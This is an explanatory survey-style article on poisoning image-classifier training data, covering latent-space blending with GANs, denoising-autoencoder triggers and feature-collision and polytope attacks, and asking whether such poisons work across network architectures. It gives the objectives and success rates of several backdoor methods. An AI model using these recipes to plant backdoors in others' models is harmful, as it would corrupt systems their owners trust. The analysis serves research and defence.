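# Poisoned training samples made in a latent space, and whether they work on any network architecture

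## Data poisoning, latent spaces and what "independent of architecture" can mean

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters samples so that a model someone else trains on them behaves as the attacker wants. Adversarial examples, which are better known, are inputs altered to mislead a model that has already been trained. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Image classifiers are vulnerable because their developers often collect training pictures from the open web, where anyone can post.

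Most methods for poisoning images change pixels. Others change an image's latent code, the short list of numbers from which a generative model rebuilds the image. The attacker finds the code, shifts it, generates a new image from it and adds that image to the training set. Some researchers argue that samples made this way affect any network trained on them, whatever its architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers).

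### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

Poisoners have three main aims. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern or change, called the trigger, is present in the input. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which a small yellow sticker made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A targeted attack makes the model err on one input picked in advance, such as one person's recording of one spoken digit. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy. For example, spammers fill their messages with words from legitimate mail until the filter that learns from those messages starts blocking legitimate mail too.

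The owner of the data may also want models trained on it to do badly on clean data, often to keep scraped photographs from being useful to the scraper. Training samples altered in this way are called unlearnable examples. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from poisoning because their purpose is defensive, but both methods change the training data to control the trained model.

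In the earliest backdoor experiments on neural networks, the attacker also falsified the labels, for example by pasting the trigger onto a picture of a truck and labelling it "cat". Only the trigger goes with that label, so a network that fits its training data has to learn the trigger. But anyone who looks at the picture will notice the wrong label. Clean-label poisons avoid this by using labels that look correct to a human, but they are weaker. When a picture of a cat is labelled "cat", the network can learn the label from the whiskers and ears and ignore the trigger. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied an inconspicuous, correctly labelled version of BadNets, the method behind the stop-sign experiment, to a fifth of the target class's training images. Across six datasets it worked on about 6 percent of test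 images on average, and on the two datasets with ten classes it did roughly as well as random guessing.

The usual remedy is to make the picture's own content harder to learn from, so that the trigger is easier to learn. One method in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) does this by blending images in a generative model's latent space.

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate. For a target class $c$, a trigger that turns an image $x$ with true class $y$ into $T(x)$, and a trained model $f$, it is

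$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y): y \neq c,\ f(T(x)) = c\}|}{|\{(x,y): y \neq c\}|}$$

over the test images. Leaving out class $c$ matters: with ten classes of equal size, a flawless model with no backdoor would otherwise score 10 percent. Researchers report the rate next to accuracy on clean images, since a backdoor that ruins ordinary performance is easy to notice. The literature on test-time attacks uses the same name for a different quantity. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, define it as the share of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification, with no poisoned training anywhere in the picture.

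The model that someone else trains on the poisoned data is the victim model. The attacker usually cannot consult it while preparing the samples, because it does not exist yet. Many attackers therefore use a stand-in, the surrogate model, and adjust the samples until they work on that. Goldblum and colleagues write the general problem as one optimisation inside another. For a targeted attack it reads

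$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} \ \mathcal{L}(F(x_t, \theta'), y_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(F(X_p \cup X_c, \theta), Y)$$

Here $X_p$ are the poisoned samples, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted changes, $X_c$ are the clean samples, $Y$ are the labels, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures error. The inner problem trains the network $F$ on the clean and poisoned samples together and yields its parameters $\theta'$. The outer problem picks the poisons so that the trained network gives the attacker's answer $y_{adv}$ on the chosen input $x_t$. Because $F$ occurs in both problems, anyone who solves them, exactly or approximately, has to choose an architecture for it. Moving from pixels to latent codes changes $\mathcal{C}$ but does not by itself remove $F$.

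### How a generative model turns a code into a picture

A colour image 600 pixels high and 1,000 wide contains 1.8 million numbers (MIT lecture slides, 2026), but neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another. Generative models exploit this repetition. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (2023) gives the usual justification, the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel grids, so a short code can hold everything that varies between them.

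A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called a code, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real photographs. After training, the generator is the part of interest. It is a function $G: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^n$ from codes to pixels, and it cannot turn an image back into a code. To edit a real photograph, the attacker therefore first has to search for the code whose generated image is closest to it. This search is called inversion, and the match is rarely exact.

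A variational autoencoder (VAE) has the return route built in. Its encoder compresses an image $x$ into a code $z$, and its decoder, which plays the generator's part, rebuilds an image $\hat{x}$ from the code. Training minimises

$$\text{error}(x, \hat{x}) + \alpha\, KL[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)]$$

where the $KL$ term measures how far the codes stray from a simple distribution $p$, usually a bell curve around zero, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. The penalty keeps the codes together in one compact cloud, which helps a point between two codes to decode to a plausible picture.

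Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced latent diffusion models, the basis of the Stable Diffusion image generators, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder first shrinks the image in height and width. At a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 short vectors. A second network learns to remove noise from such grids. To generate an image, the model starts from a grid of pure noise, denoises it step by step, and decodes the finished grid in a single pass. The best image generators still work in a learned latent space, according to *Latent Forcing* (2026). An attacker can edit any of the several codes that a latent diffusion model has for one picture: the starting noise, every partly denoised grid, and the finished grid.

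None of these codes has an entry for an individual pixel, and that is the main reason why small moves in latent space change content or style. For a small shift $\delta$,

$$G(z + \delta) \approx G(z) + J\delta$$

where $J$ is the table of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. A code of $d$ numbers can therefore push the image in at most $d$ independent directions. Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, worked with colour faces of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values, and codes of 200 numbers. To a first approximation, at most 200 of 12,288 directions are open, and because the decoder has learned to output faces, they tend to be directions in which faces vary. Changing one pixel and nothing else will almost never be among them. Creswell and colleagues found that a single fixed vector, added to the code of almost any unsmiling face, produced a smile; subtracting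 it from the code of a smiling face took the smile away. Meerza and colleagues edit a code of 512 numbers that holds the overall content of a picture, while a separate code holds the fine detail, and they report gentle shifts of lighting and tone.

It is less clear how far this carries over to latent diffusion. Sander Dieleman's blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) notes that older VAEs typically encoded a whole image as one vector, whereas modern latents keep the layout of the image as a grid. Changing one cell should then mostly affect its own part of the image, which is closer to local retouching than to a change of subject. A small latent change can also alter thousands of pixels, for example by turning a face slightly, so limiting the size of the latent change does not guarantee that the image still fits its label.

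### Two things called "latent"

Security papers also use "latent space" for a classifier's activations, the numbers its hidden layers compute. *Pick your Poison* (2023) uses the term this way and repairs backdoored classifiers by altering that space. Guo and colleagues define "latent-space attacks" as changes to a model's internal representations. NIST uses "latent" differently, in "latent backdoors", which are designed to survive later retraining of a model's last layers. "Feature space" is a clearer name for a classifier's activations.

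A generator's latent space belongs to the attacker's own tool and stays the same whatever network the victim trains, whereas a feature space belongs to one classifier and differs between architectures. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. A change to the input harms both equally, but a change to the activations, worked out on one network, typically fails on the other unless the two representations happen to line up. Some poisoning methods, such as that of Shafahi and colleagues (2018) in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, use a classifier's feature space to design the sample but add an ordinary image to the training set. Guo and colleagues write that latent-space attacks often transfer better between models, but they mean attacks in feature spaces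 on models that are already trained, so their remark is not evidence about poisons from a generator.

The title *LatentPoison* can also mislead, because the attack involves no poisoned training set. In its scenario, a sender compresses a face into a code, an attacker intercepts and alters the code, and the receiver decodes a different face. The attacker learns a small shift in the code that pushes a classifier towards the opposite label. With a VAE trained beforehand, a separate classifier rated the altered, formerly unsmiling faces as smiling with an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for genuine photographs of smiles. The classifier is correct, since the decoded faces do smile. Two of the three variants learn the alteration while the VAE is still training. Creswell and colleagues call these "poisoning", but they leave the training images unchanged.

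Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, also leave the training data unchanged. They encode a test image with a VAE, shift its latent code and decode an image meant to fool a trained classifier. A helper classifier with a different architecture from the target guides the search. The attack succeeded on about 50 percent of handwritten digits, 46 percent of faces and 80 percent of house numbers. They tested only one target architecture per dataset, so these results don't establish their claim that the attack transfers to unknown classifiers. They base that claim on the attack needing no access to the target, but this doesn't show that the images fool other networks.

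### Three claims of independence

Poisoning researchers make similar jumps, partly because they use terms loosely. Goldblum and colleagues call a backdoor attack "model-agnostic" when the same poisoned dataset works on different models, and elsewhere when the attacker built the trigger without knowledge of the model. These are separate claims, and a stronger one often accompanies them, that the effect is the same on every model.

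Samples are independent of architecture by construction if nobody used a classifier to make them. Establishing this requires a close reading of the procedure, not an experiment, and the reading sometimes reveals an unexpected classifier. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) uses a GAN to produce samples, but the target classifier is one of the GAN's three components. An attacker who generates fifty batches and keeps the one that did best on a test network has also used a classifier. Latent diffusion is a borderline case because Rombach and colleagues train their autoencoder partly with a perceptual loss, which compares images through the features of another pre-trained network, commonly one trained to classify images. The latent space may retain some trace of that network's architecture, even if the attacker never uses a classifier.

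Independence by construction also implies nothing about a sample's effect, since even an unaltered photograph has this property. The yellow sticker has it too, and that trigger is made of plain pixels, so the property is not specific to latent space.

To measure transfer across architectures, researchers have to train other networks on the same poisoned files. These networks should come from different families, such as convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, and vision transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another. Each should be compared with an otherwise identical network trained on clean data. A latent trigger can shift an image's content towards the target class, and then even a model without a backdoor will give the attacker's answer. Only the attack success above the clean network's rate is due to poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2020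 benchmark in which many poisoning methods performed worse than claimed once the architecture, optimiser or data augmentation differed from the original experiment. If a test changes all of these at once, researchers cannot tell which one caused a drop.

It is much harder to show that an attack is equally strong on every architecture. Researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap still counts as equal, train each architecture several times from different random starts, and show that the differences stay within that margin. The amount of poison also matters, because with enough of it every victim reaches 99 percent attack success, which hides any differences between architectures. The claim is false for all possible networks, since a network that ignores its input cannot learn a trigger. The version worth testing is limited to architectures that learn the clean task about equally well.

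Poisoned samples made using one architecture can still work on others, though not always equally well. Xiang and colleagues tuned a latent trigger against a surrogate model, the convolutional network ResNet-18, and then trained three other architectures on the poisoned data. On a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, the attack success rate was 84 percent for VGG13, an older convolutional design, and 50 percent for a vision transformer. On a set of celebrity faces, the attack worked better on the transformer, succeeding 98 percent of the time compared with 91 percent for VGG13.

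## Blending two images in the latent space of a GAN

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, describes an early method of making poisoned samples without a surrogate model. The attacker moves an image's latent code part of the way towards the code of an image from another class, generates a new image from the result, and stamps a small pixel trigger on it. None of these steps uses a classifier, so the samples do not depend on any classifier's architecture. The paper also tests a second method that does need a classifier, with the same dataset, trigger and victim model, so it is fairly easy to see how much weaker the attack is without one.

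### Why correct labels weaken a backdoor

The experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. The researchers first hid 100 conventional, mislabelled poisons in the training set and tried to find them. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to rank all 50,000 training images by how badly each fitted its label, and inspected the worst 300. They found more than 20 of the poisons, and the wrong labels were obvious.

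An attacker who expects this sort of inspection has to label the poisoned images correctly, which makes the attack much weaker. With wrong labels, 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 planted a working backdoor. When the researchers stamped the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack success rate passed 50 percent for only one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class. According to Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, an earlier clean-label attack also had to alter a large share of the target class, more than 30 percent.

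The cause lies in how networks learn. Training changes the weights most for the samples that the network gets most wrong. With the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$, the push on the score $s_y$ of the correct class is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_y} = 1 - p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network currently gives to that class. If the network is 99 percent sure that a picture shows a bird, the push is 0.01. If it is only 10 percent sure, the push is 0.9, ninety times as strong. A clear picture of a bird with a pattern in the corner soon becomes an easy case, because thousands of other pictures have taught the network what birds look like. From then on it barely affects the weights, and the network has little reason to connect the pattern with the label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives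 the same explanation for text classifiers.

If the bird is hard to recognise, the error stays large until the network learns another feature that predicts the label. The corner pattern is the same in every poisoned picture and much easier to learn than a distorted bird. The attacker therefore wants pictures that people still accept as birds but that are hard for networks to classify.

The researchers checked this by tracking the loss on 300 poisoned car pictures during training. With the trigger in place, the loss was about the same as on clean pictures, and often lower. When they removed the trigger, the loss on the same pictures stayed high throughout. The network relied on the trigger to classify these pictures and had not learned to recognise the cars. However, the researchers had used the classifier-based method to make these pictures hard to classify, so the check doesn't directly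 cover the GAN images.

### From two photographs to one poisoned sample

Suppose the target class is "frog". The attacker takes a photograph of a frog, $x_1$, and one of a horse, $x_2$, and finds a latent code for each by inversion, using the GAN's generator $G$:

$$z_i = \arg\min_{z} \|x_i - G(z)\|_2$$

The search minimises the Euclidean distance between the two sets of pixel values. At each step, it generates a picture from the current code, calculates how a small change to each number in the code would affect the distance, and moves the code in the direction that reduces the distance. The generator's weights stay fixed. Turner, Tsipras and Madry ran 1,000 steps for each image, with a step size of 0.1.

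The quality of this inversion is limited by the generator. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train, and trained it on just the two classes they wanted to blend. This improved its reconstructions, though a single GAN for all classes gave similar results. Even so, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the rebuilt pictures as noticeably different from the originals and the GAN-based poisons as often heavily distorted.

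With both codes in hand, the attacker mixes them and generates the result:

$$x_\tau = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau z_2\big)$$

The blend is the rebuilt frog at $\tau = 0$ and the rebuilt horse at $\tau = 1$, so $\tau = 0.2$ is a fifth of the way to the horse. Both versions of the paper print the formula with $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ swapped, and Li and colleagues copy it that way in their survey. Under the printed formula, $\tau = 0.2$ would give an image four-fifths of the way to the horse but still labelled "frog". The swap looks like a mistake, because the paper's sample pictures, results and formula for blending pixels all fit the order above.

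The attacker then stamps the trigger, a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels, in one corner of the blended image and keeps the label "frog". At test time, the attacker stamps the same pattern on an ordinary photograph, with no inversion or blending. The latent edit therefore only helps the network learn the trigger.

The GAN's discriminator doesn't assign classes, so it doesn't count as a classifier here. A classifier is involved only in the choice of $\tau$. Turner and colleagues chose 0.2 partly because it worked better than smaller values against their victim model. I wouldn't count this as much of a breach, since an attacker could choose the same value by eye. Larger values make the images harder to classify, but the images typically stay plausible only up to about 0.2.

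### Results against a single victim

The victim was a ResNet, trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images. Turner and colleagues poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 images of one class. The paper gives these amounts as percentages of that class, which can make the number of poisoned images sound larger than it is. For example, 300 images are 6 percent of the class but 0.6 percent of the training set. With 300 poisoned images, a batch contains 0.3 of them on average, and about three batches in four contain none.

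They tried four values of $\tau$ on the deer class. At 0 and 0.1 the attack did about as well as stamping the trigger on untouched photographs. At 0.2 and 0.3 it did clearly better with 300 poisoned images. The result for $\tau = 0$ is a useful control because those pictures went through inversion and generation without any blending, so any damage from the GAN wasn't enough on its own to make the backdoor work. Across all ten classes, blending at 0.2 improved on the untouched photographs mainly at 75 and 300 images.

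Accuracy on clean test images stayed at its normal level of about 87 percent, or 92 percent with data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), except when the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified clean test images from it, so overall accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points.

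*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* also reports a version for attackers without a generative model, who average the pixels of two pictures instead. It beat the plain trigger but was generally weaker than the GAN method. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second picture in each pixel blend came from a different dataset, CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet. Neither method needs a classifier, so the GAN method is stronger but no more independent of the network architecture.

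The classifier-based method did better than both. It starts from a trained surrogate with parameters $\theta$ and looks for the small change that most increases the surrogate's loss on the correct label $y$:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

This is the standard recipe for an adversarial example, except that the attacker puts the altered picture into the training set. For most experiments the researchers limited the Euclidean size of the change to $\varepsilon = 300$, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an evenly spread change of that size moves each by about 5. As surrogates they used networks that had been hardened against adversarial examples, because large changes computed on such networks tend to look like a real object from another class. With only 75 poisoned images, the attack success rate passed 50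 percent for half of the classes. (Xiang and colleagues later got an average of just 2.4 percent from a baseline they credit to this paper, but Xiang and colleagues mention re-training an adversarial model for it, which points to this method and not to the GAN.)

### Why blending lost to adversarial perturbations

Both methods make pictures harder to classify, so the gap needs explaining. Turner, Tsipras and Madry suspect that blended pictures are too blurry. In a simplified model, suppose that the trigger adds a fixed amount $w$ to the score of the target class $c$. For a test picture $x$ of class $y$, the backdoor works if

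$$w > s_y(x) - s_c(x)$$

A sharp photograph of a horse has a high horse score and a low frog score, so $w$ has to be large for the trigger to change the label to "frog". A smudged training picture has no strong features of any class, so a small $w$ is enough to get it right, and training then does little to increase $w$ further. But an adversarially perturbed frog contains strong features of some wrong class. The network can label it "frog" only if the trigger outweighs them, just as it must outweigh the horse's features at test time.

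To test the idea, they added random Gaussian noise to pictures of dogs before stamping the trigger. A little noise made the attack stronger, but enough noise to wipe out the dog made it much weaker. This fits the explanation and shows that "harder is better" holds only while the picture keeps some content. The evidence is indirect, because the test doesn't show that the blended pictures had lost their content. Repeating the attack with a sharper generator would be more direct. If blur was the problem, the weakness may be due more to the GANs of the time than to latent blending itself.

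### No test on a second architecture

The paper doesn't claim that its poisons work on every architecture. Under its threat model, the attacker normally knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, though the GAN method happens not to use knowledge of the architecture.

An appendix tests an attacker with less knowledge, but only for the adversarial perturbations. It provides no evidence about the GAN method, which doesn't use a surrogate network. The researchers trained a VGG-style surrogate, chosen as perhaps the design least similar to their ResNet, on 50,000 images from CINIC-10. The resulting poisons were weaker than those from a surrogate that matched the victim, but still much better than the plain trigger. The experiment changed the surrogate's architecture and training data together, so the loss of strength could come from either.

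Both versions of the paper test the GAN-made poisons only on the same ResNet design. The method's independence from architecture therefore follows from its procedure alone, and neither version measures whether the poisons work on other architectures.

Even if the attack works on any architecture, it also depends on other parts of the training setup. When the victim model's owner used data augmentation, a trigger in one corner became almost useless, because flips and crops moved it or cut it off. Copying the pattern into all four corners fixed this, and augmentation then helped the attack. These tests used adversarial perturbations, but the GAN method uses the same corner pattern, so it should have the same problem.

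### Hard for which network?

Later work supports the idea that difficult pictures make better clean-label poisons, though most of it selects pictures that are already difficult instead of altering easy ones. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10 with a simple patch. The attack success rate was 37 percent when they chose pictures of the target class at random, 72 percent when they chose those that a network most often got right and then wrong again during training, and 82 percent when they also favoured pictures that the network confused with many different classes. The pattern extends beyond images. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless programs make better poisons if they resemble malware.

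But a picture is hard only for some particular network, and a theorem by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, makes this explicit. They give an upper bound on how often a triggered picture fails to get the attacker's label. One of its conditions is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_c}\big[g_c(x + P(x))\big] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the distribution of pictures of the target class, $P(x)$ is the attacker's change, and $g_c$ is the confidence of a clean network $g$ that the changed picture belongs to the class. The smaller $\epsilon$ is, the tighter the bound. In the theorem, $g$ and the victim are networks of a given depth and width, so what counts as "hard" still depends on the architecture. The theorem doesn't directly cover the GAN attack, because it assumes that the attacker makes the same kind of change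 in training and at test time, whereas Turner and colleagues blend only in training.

Blended images are made without a classifier, but that doesn't guarantee that they work on any classifier. A frog shifted towards a horse is plausibly harder for most networks to classify, since the picture itself looks less like a frog. An adversarial perturbation has no such general reason to be hard for a network other than the surrogate. But how much harder a blended frog is, and how readily the network relies on the trigger instead, can still vary between architectures.

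Even very simple poisons vary this way. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, include a baseline that picks 500 CIFAR-10 pictures of the target class at random and adds a fixed trigger. No classifier is involved, so these samples are as independent by construction as the GAN blends. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Trigger | ResNet18 victim | VGG19 victim |
|---|---|---|
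| Small patch (BadNets) | 45.0 | 78.4 |
| Faint second image over the whole picture (Blended) | 37.6 | 23.8 |
| Faint wave pattern (SIG) | 60.5 | 45.5 |

The patch worked far better on VGG19, while the two triggers that cover the whole picture worked better on ResNet18, so neither network was easier to attack with every trigger. The gaps are too large to call the triggers equally effective on both networks. Random variation between training runs may explain some of the difference, but probably not a gap of 33 points.

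Selecting difficult pictures narrowed the gap for the patch. Nguyen and colleagues used a pre-trained network to find the pictures least like the rest of their class. With 250 such pictures, the patch's success rate rose from 31 to 86 percent on ResNet18 and from 63 to 81 percent on VGG19. On a dataset of traffic signs, the same selection raised the rate on ResNet18 only from 6 to 10 percent.

### A trigger from a denoising autoencoder

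Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) later claimed more explicitly, in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, that their attack needs no knowledge of the victim, including its architecture. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to restore damaged pictures. Theirs learns to remove marks the attacker has added, such as dark red lines along the edges of objects, dark red dots at corners, or a 20 percent mix of random noise.

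To poison a picture, the attacker adds the marks and runs the result through the autoencoder. The output looks much like the original, but faint traces of the marks remain and act as the trigger. These traces differ from picture to picture, and moving them from one picture to another activated the backdoor less than 2 percent of the time. Like the GAN method, this one poisons pictures without using a classifier. But the attacker never edits a latent code, and every poisoned picture gets the target label, whatever it shows. Because this isn't a clean-label attack, it avoids the main difficulty that Turner and colleagues faced.

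With 10 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99.8 percent of the time on both a ResNet-18 that classified ImageNet photographs and a VGG-16 that recognised celebrity faces. With 1 percent poisoned, it succeeded 94 to 95 percent of the time on the ResNet-18 and more than 99 percent on the VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the autoencoders, using the one trained on faces to poison the ImageNet photographs and vice versa, and success stayed above 99.8 percent.

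That swap is good evidence that the autoencoder can be reused on other data, but we can learn little from it about architecture, because each dataset had only one victim design. According to the paper, the trigger generator also transfers to other models for the same task, but no two architectures were trained on the same poisoned set. The gap at 1 percent could come from the networks, the pictures or the number of classes. At 10 percent there is hardly any gap, and an ordinary visible patch did just as well, with 99.7 and 100 percent.

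The experiments also don't show what the victim networks learned. An autoencoder leaves traces, such as slight blurring, even on a picture without added marks. If all the poisoned pictures have passed through it and the clean ones haven't, a network could learn to detect these traces and ignore the marks. One could settle this by running unmarked test pictures through the autoencoder and counting how many get the target label, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

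## Matching the internal features of a surrogate classifier

Attacks that work in a classifier's feature space need no generative model. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary training photograph until its activations in a surrogate classifier match those of a different picture. Because these poisons are made using the surrogate's architecture, they can at best transfer to other architectures, and how well they transfer varies a great deal.

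### Making two pictures collide

The simplest attack of this kind is feature collision, from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, say one particular photograph of a fish, which the victim model should later call a dog. The attacker also picks a base image $x_b$, an ordinary photograph of a dog. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations of the surrogate's last hidden layer, the poison is

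$$x_p = \arg\min_x \ \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta \|x - x_b\|_2^2$$

The first term pulls the activations towards those of the fish, the second keeps the pixels close to the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The search alternates between bringing the features closer to the fish's and moving the pixels back towards the dog. The resulting image still looks like a dog, so a human labels it correctly.

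The attack suits a victim who uses transfer learning, which means taking an already trained network, freezing all its layers except the last, and training that one on new data. The frozen layers are called the feature extractor. The last layer draws a flat boundary between the classes in feature space. Because the poison lies among the fish but has the label "dog", training tilts the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target lies at almost the same point, so it usually ends up on that side too. In 1,099 trials with a frozen InceptionV3 network, a single poison was enough every time. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues warn that this task was unusually easy. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

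If the victim retrains every layer, the collision tends not to last, because the network can adjust its early layers so that the poison's features move back among those of its own class. The boundary then hardly moves. To reach success rates of up to 60 percent in this setting, the researchers needed about 50 poisons, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor. Their trigger is a small coloured patch. The attacker pastes it onto an image from a source class to get $\tilde{s}$, takes an image $t$ from the class that the model should wrongly choose, and solves

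$$\min_x \ \|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - t\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps the change to each pixel value below $\varepsilon$, usually 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The poison looks like $t$ and has the right label, and the patch never appears in the training set. To make the trigger work on new images and in any position, Saha and colleagues optimise many poisons together. At every step they draw new source images, paste the patch in random places, pair each poison with a patched image that is close to it in feature space, and reduce the distance between the two. They computed the features with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. In a two-class test, a patch covering less than 2 percent of the picture cut accuracy on source-class images from 98 to 40 percent.

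### Why a collision may exist in only one network

Consider an image with just two pixels, $u$ and $v$, and two networks that each compute a single feature from it:

$$\phi_A = u + 10v \qquad \phi_B = u - 10v$$

Suppose $v$ is zero in all ordinary images. Both features then equal $u$ on these images, and the two networks agree. Dogs have $u$ near 0 and fish near 1, so either network can separate them with a boundary at 0.5.

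The attacker starts from a dog at $(0, 0)$, may change each pixel by at most 0.1, and wants to match the feature value of a fish at $(1, 0)$. In network A, setting $v$ to 0.1 gives the poison the same feature value as the fish, 1. In network B, the same poison has the value $-1$, which is further from the fish than the unaltered dog was. If the owner of network A trains its last layer on the poison with the label "dog", the boundary has to move past 1, and the network then classifies the fish as a dog. Network B already classifies the poison correctly, so its boundary can stay where it is.

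Real feature spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the difficulty is the same. Clean data don't determine how a network responds to the small, unnatural changes that the attacker relies on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, note that a small distance in one network's features doesn't guarantee a small distance in another's.

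An obvious fix is to require a collision in several surrogates at once. In the example, this makes a disguise impossible, because both features equal 1 only at $(1, 0)$, which is the fish itself. Zhu and colleagues met a milder form of the problem when they tried to make pictures of hooks collide with a fish across an ensemble of surrogates. Parts of the fish became visible in the poisons, including a tail in one and nearly a whole fish in another.

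### Surrounding the target instead

Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that each poison match the target. Their convex polytope attack makes several poisons that surround the target in feature space. In the two-pixel example, the attacker could use poisons at $(0, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.1)$. Their features are 1 and $-1$ in network A, and $-1$ and 1 in network B. In both networks the fish, at 1, lies on the line segment between them. A linear classifier that labels both ends of a segment "dog" must also label everything between them "dog".

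With $k$ poisons $x_j$, base images $b_j$ and $m$ surrogates $\phi_i$, the general objective is

$$\min_{x_j,\, c_{ij}} \ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

The weights $c_{ij}$ for each surrogate are non-negative and add up to 1, and no pixel of $x_j$ may differ from the corresponding pixel of $b_j$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The weights can differ between surrogates, as in the example, where all the weight is on one poison for network A and on the other for network B. Dividing by the size of the target's features keeps a surrogate with large activations from dominating the sum.

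Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates from six architectures to make five poisoned pictures of ships, intended to make a victim classify a picture of a frog as a ship. Only the last layer of each victim was fine-tuned, on 500 images. Feature collision, with the same ensemble, succeeded at most half the time on each of eight victim architectures. The polytope attack succeeded about 50 percent of the time or more on most of them. Two of the eight, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, were not among the surrogates, so the attack did transfer across architectures, though on a fairly easy task.

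One weakness of the attack is that its objective does not reward moving the target further into the polytope once it is just inside. In the two-pixel example, the fish lies at the end of the segment. In a third network with the feature $u + 9v$, the poisons would be at 0.9 and $-0.9$, and the fish would fall outside.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed all the weights at $1/k$, so that the average of the poisons' features has to match the target:

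$$\min_{x_j} \ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

This puts the target near the centre and removes the slowest part of the calculation. Making five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. On victims that retrained all their layers, the basic version raised average success by about 18 percentage points over the convex polytope attack, and a version that averages over three random variants of each surrogate raised it by about 27. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights, to check that the improvement came from centring the target and not just from fixing the weights. More even weights generally did better, especially on architectures absent from the surrogates.

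Centring did not help in every setting. When victims retrained all their layers, both attacks transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, which is very different from the surrogates used in that test. Both attacks also depended on which images the attacker used to train the surrogates. In most experiments, these were the same images used to train the victim's feature extractor. When the two sets of images did not overlap, success rates fell to between 20 and 25 percent, and Bullseye Polytope was hardly better than its predecessor. An attack can therefore transfer to a new architecture partly because the attacker knows what data the victim trained on.

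### The 2021 benchmark

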